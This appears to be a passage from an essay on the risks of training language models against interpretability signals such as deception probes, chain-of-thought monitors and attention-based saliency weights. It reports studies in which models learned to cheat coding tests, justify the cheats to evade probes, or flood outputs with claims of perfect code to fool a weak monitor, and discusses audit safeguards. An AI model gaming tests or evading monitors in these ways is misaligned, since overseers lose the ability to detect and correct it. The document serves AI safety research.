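The essay ranks four methods from riskiest to safest: backpropagating through the probe, using a probe in the reward, using a probe on a frozen copy, and Byrnes's separation of beliefs from desires. Backpropagating through the probe is riskiest because cheating may involve much of the network, while the probe reads only a single direction. Gradient descent can rotate that direction far more easily than it can unlearn the cheating.

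The argument is convincing for early training but less so for later rounds, when undetected cheats can build up. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on coding problems where the model could see the test it had to pass, with a deception probe in the reward. Some models learned to evade the probe by writing a cheat and justifying it as good engineering, or by openly admitting to it. But *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that combining a strong enough probe penalty with a strong pull towards the original model produced honest models that passed as many tests as models with no incentive to cheat.

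How easily a model can evade a probe also depends on which feature the probe detects. Evasion is easy if the model can change the feature without doing worse at the task, and hard if the task requires that feature. Conflict between rewards also matters. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study which found that rewards on the chain of thought made it harder to monitor when they conflicted with the reward for the output.

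The same idea applies to rewarding a model for attending to the evidence in an image. This reward and the accuracy reward encourage the same behavior when the model needs the evidence to answer, but when a shortcut is enough, the easiest solution may be to attend to the evidence and still answer from the shortcut.

### Which arguments apply to saliency signals

Mowshowitz warns that blocking the gradient isn't enough. He quotes a joke about putting a chain of thought in a stop-gradient box, in which one character points out that "there is still selection pressure". Detaching a token weight also blocks the gradient, but the answer checker still determines which responses count as better, whereas a monitor in the reward affects that ranking directly.

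The one exception arises when the average token weight differs between responses. Suppose two correct responses each have an advantage of 1, but their raw token weights average 1.5 and 0.5. Training reinforces the first roughly three times as strongly, so among correct responses it favours those with high saliency scores. Rescaling the weights to average 1 in every response removes this preference. Boosting the top 40% of tokens in every response, as Li and colleagues do, also avoids it.

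| How the signal enters training | Does training favour a particular reading? | Main risk to the signal as a check |
|---|---|---|
| Detached token weight, same average in every response | Not directly | The signal drifts as the model changes |
| Choosing which features to overwrite | Indirectly, by teaching the model to ignore low-gradient features | Deletion tests resemble the training |
| Term in the loss | Yes | The reading changes more than the model's reliance does |
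| Part of the reward | Yes, by favouring responses that score well | The model writes text that scores well for the wrong reason |

Yudkowsky's premise therefore doesn't hold for a detached, normalised weight, because no attention map counts as bad and the model gains nothing by hiding one. The weight still breaks Mowshowitz's rule as worded, which covers any use of information about how the model reached its output, though his reason for the rule is much weaker here. Kokotajlo's requirement still applies, because a map that has drifted is a poor test whatever caused the drift.

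People can also bring back the selection pressure that detaching removes. If a team trains ten models with attention weights and releases the one with the tidiest maps, it has selected for tidy maps. Baker and colleagues raise a similar concern about fixing only the training-task flaws that a monitor finds, though they had no evidence that this caused harm.

### Damage that nobody intended

Researchers mostly use attention-weighted training to raise benchmark scores, without a detector in mind. Nanda guesses that training on internals purely for capabilities would damage audits less than training on them for safety. But ordinary training can damage a safety tool even when the tool isn't used in training.

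Taufeeque and colleagues also trained models on the same coding task with no probe in the reward. A length penalty made cheating the best strategy, and the models learned to cheat. The AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, which at the lower end is worse than guessing. The share of responses that called this kind of cheating acceptable rose from 10–40% to 45–65%, so the models may have come to represent it as honest. A new probe trained on examples from the coding task still detected the cheating perfectly. Adding a probe penalty did not make the shift larger.

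Chains of thought can change in the same way. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that training against a monitor given only the output can still make the reasoning look safer than it is. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may also write safe-looking reasoning. Such reasoning can also make a safe output more likely, so training reinforces both.

*Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, from the research group Aether, tests whether training against one detector damages others. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the same kind of coding task and penalised it whenever one detector, either a language model or a probe, found a solution suspicious. They then measured how well the other detectors separated cheats from honest solutions, using

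$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\mathrm{cheat}} - \mu_{\mathrm{honest}}}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average suspicion score for each group and $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores. Training against a probe made the language-model monitors worse, and training against a weak language-model monitor made the probes worse. Training against a strong monitor made most of the other detectors better. The error bars are wide, and the results come from one model and one task.

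In one run, the model learned to fool a weak monitor by repeating hundreds of times that its code was perfect. It did this in honest solutions too, which made them look suspicious to a strong monitor not used in training. That monitor's $d'$ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, equivalent to a fall in AUC from 0.996 to 0.810. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so they too lost accuracy only because the text had changed.

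Signals that look unrelated can therefore fail together. Closely related signals are probably at greater risk, as the clothing experiments suggested for gradient maps. By analogy, after training with attention weights in the loss, attention from another layer would be a weak independent check, and a perturbation test would be a better one.

### Safeguards and their costs

**Reserving a signal for audits** protects it from direct optimisation, but developers then can't use it in training, even if it would work well there. Goodfire suggests training with tools that need little compute, because training has to run quickly, and keeping slow, thorough ones such as activation oracles for the final test. It acknowledges that many tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent information, which limits how independent they can be. Given the Aether results, developers also need evidence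 that the reserved signal still works after their kind of training.

How developers respond to a failed audit also matters. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts an argument by Matt MacDermott about a developer whose training ideas produce an aligned model 10% of the time. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a model can easily learn to fool it. If the developer trains against the test, every model passes and still only about 10% are aligned. If the developer instead discards each model that fails and tries another idea, the chance that a model which passes is aligned is

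$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

Only 18% of models pass, so getting one that does takes between five and six training runs on average, and half of the models that pass are still misaligned. Checking the reserved signal a few times during training would catch problems earlier and waste less compute. But if developers keep adjusting the training until the signal looks good, they are optimising the signal they meant to reserve.

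**Refitting a tool** can recover information that has moved within the model, but it needs labelled examples of the right kind. In the coding experiments, general deception probes did badly even when trained on the finished model, and only examples from the coding task restored detection. Developers who don't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect won't have those examples. Resetting a detector's threshold is a smaller repair, which helps when every score has fallen but cheats still score higher than honest solutions.

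Nanda expects refitting a probe repeatedly during training to work better as a training method than refitting it after training, but eventually to produce models that no probe can read. The harmfulness experiments with updated probes support his expectation that the method works better. They showed little sign of models becoming unreadable to probes, but they lasted only 30 to 50 steps, so they can't rule this out for longer training.

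**Keeping a comparison checkpoint** from before training lets auditors run the same text through the original and trained models, so they can separate changes in activations from changes in writing. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes an experiment in which Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for writing harmful text that a probe missed. When they ran identical text through both models, about 30% of the evasion remained, so that part came from changed activations and the rest from changed writing.

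Storing a checkpoint costs little, but a control model trained without the saliency signal is also needed to separate the signal's effect from ordinary drift. This could double the cost of training a large model. A cheaper option would be to split the run near the end and train two short branches, one with the signal and one without, though this would miss changes that develop slowly.

### What developers say they do

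Developers' public statements mostly concern chains of thought. Baker and colleagues recommended against putting strong optimisation pressure on them, and Mowshowitz quotes a reader who noted that Anthropic had stated the same policy. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advised developers to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", all else equal, and to report how well others can monitor their models' reasoning.

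Both companies have broken this rule by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), a technical error exposed chains of thought to the training signal in several Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had affected a smaller number of Opus 4.6 training episodes. OpenAI reported that a grader with access to the chain of thought had scored 1.5% of the training responses for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

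No leading developer is known to have said whether it trains its released models on attention maps, gradients or probe scores. Nanda wrote in February 2026 that he would be very surprised if this happened soon, because it would mean changing complicated and highly optimised training software. A reader replied that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days at most. Another commenter noted that many reward models are already much like probes, since they read a score from a network's final activations. But a reward model is usually a separate network from the model being trained, so it most closely resembles a probe on a frozen copy of that model.

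The tools are becoming easier to get. On its page *Large Language Models*, Goodfire offers to work with companies that train foundation models, and reports that filtering training data with probes reduced one harmful behaviour by 63%. By July 2026 it had also announced a private test version of Silico, a training platform on which it had reproduced its method of using probes as rewards.

**Disclosure** would help outside auditors choose a signal that training hadn't touched. For attention-based training, a useful disclosure would cover which heads and layers were used, whether the signal was live or frozen, whether gradients flowed through it, and what share of training used it. Disclosure takes almost no compute, though it could reveal details that a company wants to keep from competitors. It also depends on the company knowing what it trained on, and the accidents show that it may not.

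Even an accurate disclosure can leave the size of the damage unclear. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes a hypothetical model that mentions misaligned goals in 0.1% of the chains of thought that a grader sees, and gets a lower reward each time. The model learns to stop mentioning them, but little else in its reasoning changes, so a general score for how easy its reasoning is to monitor would stay the same. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons.
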